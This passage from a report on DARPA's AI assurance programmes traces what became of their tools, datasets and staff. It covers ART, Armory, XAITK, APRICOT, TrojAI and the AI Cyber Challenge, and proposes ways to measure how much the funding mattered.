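ART is the most downloaded of these tools, but DARPA did not start it. Its public code dates from March 2018, 11 months before the GARD solicitation, according to Ecosyste.ms' *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a record from a service that tracks open-source projects. IBM moved ART to the Linux Foundation's AI arm in July 2020, so a separate organisation hosted it while GARD was running. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* states in its acknowledgement that DARPA "partially" supported the work.

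GARD extended ART, which DARPA wanted to make "a definitive standard" by adding datasets and evaluation methods. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that ART was meant for people who build AI systems and Armory for people who test them.

ART's developers kept working on it after the programme ended, and published version 1.20.1 on 7 July 2025, more than a year after GARD handed its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. By May 2025, 138 people had proposed changes to the code. ClickPy recorded 33,000 downloads of the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* package a month in May 2025, and pepy.tech recorded 27,716 a month in June 2026, with a total of 1.9 million. The two services may count downloads differently, so the apparent 16% fall may not be real. The June monthly figure also includes automated downloads, and about 19 teams like the one in the example above could produce all of it.

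Maintenance appears to have slowed. Version 1.20.1 was still the latest in June 2026, and it has a serious security flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes the flaw, which is in a component that tests models on Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. The component accepts text for two settings and runs it as code, so an attacker who can supply that text can take over the machine. The flaw does not affect people who use only the rest of ART.

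### Armory's move to the Pentagon

Armory is a better test of what GARD left behind, because the programme paid for it from the beginning. Two Six published 46 versions between February 2020 and November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. The code has not changed since 19 January 2024. In August 2025 an automated check gave Armory 0 out of 10 for maintenance.

Two Six Technologies planned to stop work on this version of Armory. Its *Armory open-source strategy* explains that in 2023 the company copied the code for use in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme in which the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, develops software for testing AI models. The company first kept the copy on a closed server because the CDAO had not decided how to handle open-source software. It then rewrote much of the code and published the result as a replacement, armory-library.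 According to a notice preserved by Socket, everyone outside GARD should use the new version.

The replacement for GARD's Armory, *armory-library*, is easier to install and to combine with other software. Armory ran each evaluation inside a self-contained software environment, whereas programmers can call *armory-library* from their own code. Two Six Technologies credits both DARPA and JATIC in the library's acknowledgement.

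The company promised the other JATIC teams a new version every quarter. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* shows a release on 26 June 2024 and no more by the end of August 2025. Three contributors made 73 changes in the year to July 2025, but anyone who installed the package in the usual way still got the June 2024 version.

Few people outside JATIC seem to use armory-library, which had 61 downloads in a month, compared with tens of thousands for ART. Public download counts would not include people who got the software through the Pentagon's own server, so they are weak evidence about military use. They do suggest that the wide community DARPA hoped for around the testbed has not formed.

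Only Two Six employees can approve changes to the public code. This makes it hard for outsiders to insert malicious code, but it also makes the official version depend on one company's contracts. The licence allows anyone to copy the code and develop it independently, but it has so few users that there may be nobody willing to do so.

### XAITK and the survival of saliency maps

According to *XAITK* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2021), the Explainable AI Toolkit was meant to bring the programme's results together and help other organisations adopt them. The paper describes the toolkit as a searchable collection of separate contributions from the research teams and a common software framework. The software company Kitware built the framework and has continued to develop a part of it called xaitk-saliency.

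The package makes saliency maps, mainly for image models. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the software runs the model on many copies of a picture, each with a different area hidden, and then works out which hidden areas changed the model's answer most.

Suppose a model identifies a cat in a picture with 90% confidence. If its confidence falls to 50% with the ears hidden and to 88% with a patch of carpet hidden, the ears get a score of 40 and the carpet gets 2, so the ears appear brighter on the map. The software works with almost any image model because it needs no access to the model's weights, but it has to run the model many times. One example in the paper uses 500 altered copies of one picture.

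Hu and colleagues used the package to compare two object detectors on photographs taken by drones. The detectors had fairly similar scores on a standard accuracy measure, 30.8 and 25.9. The maps suggested that the higher-scoring one recognised pedestrians by their heads and feet, and the other by their torsos. An engineer could use the same method to check whether a model recognises an aircraft by its wings or its shadow. Hu and colleagues left open whether the quality of these maps indicates how well a model will do on new data.

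This package preserves only part of XAI's research. In 2023 all its methods produced saliency maps, so it had no equivalent of Oregon State's reward bars, which had revealed a flaw in a game-playing agent. Maps of this general kind, shown on their own, had not significantly helped people in the Oregon State or Georgia Tech experiments. Saliency maps suit a toolkit because they are easy to standardise and work on many models, but those properties have little to do with how much the maps help users.

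Hu and colleagues also wrote their package for different users, mainly data scientists, researchers and other machine-learning specialists rather than DARPA's analysts and operators. The tool may be more useful to these specialists because, when looking for faults, they can follow up a suspicious map with further tests.

XAITK's later funding is well documented. Kitware was already discussing it with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the CDAO, around the end of XAI. The package then became part of JATIC, and XAITK's documentation for the JATIC extension credits the CDAO. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how models perform under changes such as those caused by a particular sensor. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes it as a one-year contract to move the tools into more operational settings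 and get more of the department to use them. These aims imply that use was still limited three years after XAI ended.

In February 2026, DepScope listed 21 versions of the *xaitk-saliency* software package and 377 downloads a week. DepScope's automated rating gave the package 20 out of 25 for maintenance but 3 out of 20 for popularity.

XAITK also had competitors that did not depend on the programme. Hu and colleagues list IBM's AIX360, Facebook's Captum and Microsoft's InterpretML. XAITK differed usefully from these by working with models built in any machine-learning framework, but explainability software would clearly have existed without DARPA.

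### A new sponsor under a new name

Armory and XAITK now depend on the CDAO's priorities. A July 2026 copy of CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still listed JATIC and described its purpose as testing whether models are robust, resilient, explainable and competent. GARD worked on robustness and XAI on explainability, so military demand for their subjects has outlasted the programmes.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes will continue. The announcement names the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform but not JATIC. The office also moved its public information to a new website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the office to publish as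 much as the CDAO did. Without that information, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the tools are still in use.

### Datasets and test problems

Datasets need less upkeep than software. The photographs of printed adversarial patches in GARD's APRICOT dataset will still open in ten years, but the attacks are fixed, so a detector that resists all of them may still fail against a newer one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, directs readers to the dataset and GARD's other products, which makes them easier to find but does not show that anyone uses them.

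The TrojAI evaluators' collection of models was useful outside the programme. An XAI team applied its tool for inspecting poisoned training data to a TrojAI dataset. Such reuse saves researchers from training and labelling hundreds of models themselves. Like APRICOT, though, the collection will become less useful as models and attacks change.

The AI Cyber Challenge's test problems have been easier to reuse than its winning systems. DARPA published four of the seven finalists' systems on the day of the results and promised to release the others, along with the challenges and the data recorded during the competition. Researchers had to rework Atlantis before they could use it, whereas Team Atlanta's members and Prism's developers have tested newer AI agents on flaws from the competition.

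This difference is expected, because a cyber reasoning system combines dozens of programs and depends on particular language models, which companies soon replace. A planted flaw is a piece of old code with a known fault, and a new AI agent can attempt it without the original software. Planted flaws will become less useful as models learn the published answers, which PatchBench found had happened with other known fixes.

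Assured Autonomy's lasting outputs are harder to identify because several sponsors often supported the same group, as at Stanford. Cofer still listed the Marabou verifier as a suitable tool in 2023, a year after the programme's scheduled end, but that does not show how much DARPA contributed to its development.

### Where the people went

No agency appears to have published how many doctoral students these programmes funded or where they later worked. The programmes must have funded many, since universities did most of GARD's research.

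The documented careers mostly belong to senior people:

- **Kathleen Fisher** went from managing HACMS at DARPA to leading ARIA.
- **Matt Turek** led a computer vision team at Kitware before joining DARPA in 2018 and taking over XAI.
- **Jennifer Wang** trained as a neuroscientist, then gave DARPA technical support on both XAI and GARD.
- **Members of Team Atlanta** continued their research on automated patching after the competition.

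These cases show that experience passed from one programme to another, but they provide little evidence about training. Fisher and Turek were already established when they joined DARPA. None of the four cases involves a company founded on a programme's research, or a student who learned the subject on a programme and then joined an AI laboratory or a government safety institute. Such people probably exist, given how many researchers the programmes paid and how fast AI companies have hired.

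Organisations also carry experience from one programme to the next. Two Six used what it had learned from GARD in JATIC. Kitware worked on XAI's toolkit, then on JATIC, and is now running tests for AI Quantified. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes a newer toolkit, MAGNET, for evaluating generative AI, and attributes the company's testing tools to ten years of research funded by DARPA and the CDAO. This continuity may matter more than any single piece of software, because a team that has built one evaluation system can build the next faster. It also means the same few contractors get much of the benefit.

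Most of the people who built Armory have stopped working on it. The project's records list 35 contributors over its history, including some from IBM and the research organisation MITRE, though a few people appear under more than one name. Three were active in the year to July 2025, including the most prolific contributor and one who had joined within the year. Enough knowledge remained to keep the code going. The records do not show whether those who stopped took their skills to other AI assurance work or left the field.

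Doctoral theses usually acknowledge the contracts that paid for them, and each programme's contract numbers are known. A researcher could search theses for those numbers to get a proper count of the students each programme funded, then look up their jobs five years later. The agencies could do this more easily, since they have the performers' reports.

### How often DARPA's results reach users

In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this question across DARPA. It considered 150 programmes completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but could not give a reliable transition rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. GAO therefore examined ten programmes in more detail. The most important factors in their success were demand from the military or companies and DARPA's own sustained interest in the research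 area.

Armory and XAITK later followed this pattern. The Pentagon needed software for testing AI models, and an office responsible for that work had money to spend. XAI's tools gained a customer even though the programme had not shown which of its three strategies for explanation worked best. A programme's tools can therefore be adopted even if it doesn't meet its technical goals. A team could also meet every target and still not have its work adopted, because it was designed for a kind of model that nobody uses any more.

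Without a reliable rate, people tend to argue from famous successes. When an interviewer asked Draper what DARPA had done recently, he mentioned mRNA vaccines. David Gunning managed an earlier DARPA programme that produced technology behind Apple's Siri. These successes can justify a lot of failed research, but they don't show how much a typical programme leaves behind.

### Would the tools exist anyway?

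Tools still in use are easier to find than abandoned ones. If 12 teams each built a tool and one is still in use, the other 11 may appear only as broken links in old papers. Someone who searches for the programme today will probably find the one in use and may conclude that the programme produced lasting software.

A tool may survive for reasons that have little to do with the programme. ART existed before GARD and had the support of a large company. DARPA may also have chosen it because it was already doing well, in which case its later growth would be weak evidence that GARD helped.

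A fair comparison would start from the proposals rather than from what is available now. For each programme, researchers would list every tool and dataset that the funded teams promised. They would make the same list for teams whose proposals reviewers judged good enough but the agency had no money to fund. They would check both lists two and five years after the programme ended. They could ask whether an outsider can still install each tool and run it on a current model, and whether anyone outside the original team has used or changed it. They could follow the two groups' students in the same way.

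The programme added less than it seemed to if the unfunded teams built similar tools with other money, and more if they dropped the idea. Comparing funded and unfunded teams would probably understate the benefit of open-source programmes such as GARD, because the unfunded teams could use GARD's tools too.

The agencies would need to open their files to researchers, who would have to combine several programmes to get a clear answer. Suppose that, in one programme, tools from 6 of 12 funded teams survive, compared with 3 of 12 unfunded ones. Even if funding made no difference, and nine of the 24 tools were going to survive anyway, the funded group would do at least this well about one time in five.

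For ART, they could instead compare its growth with that of a similar library that DARPA did not fund:

effect of funding = (ART after − ART before) − (other library after − other library before)

With made-up numbers, suppose ART went from 5 regular contributors to 20 during GARD, while a comparison library went from 5 to 12. ART gained 15 and the comparison library gained 7, so GARD's estimated effect is 8 contributors, about half of ART's growth. The estimate is fair only if the two libraries were growing at the same rate before GARD began.

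The AI Cyber Challenge comes closer to a natural experiment. DARPA gave $2 million to each of the top seven teams in the semifinal and nothing to the eighth. Teams just above and below the cutoff were probably of similar ability, so a large difference in what they did afterwards would be good evidence that the prize mattered. Counting public releases would automatically favour the finalists, because they had to release their systems as open-source software. It would be better to count the flaws that each team's technology has since fixed in real projects, or the team members who still work on automated security.
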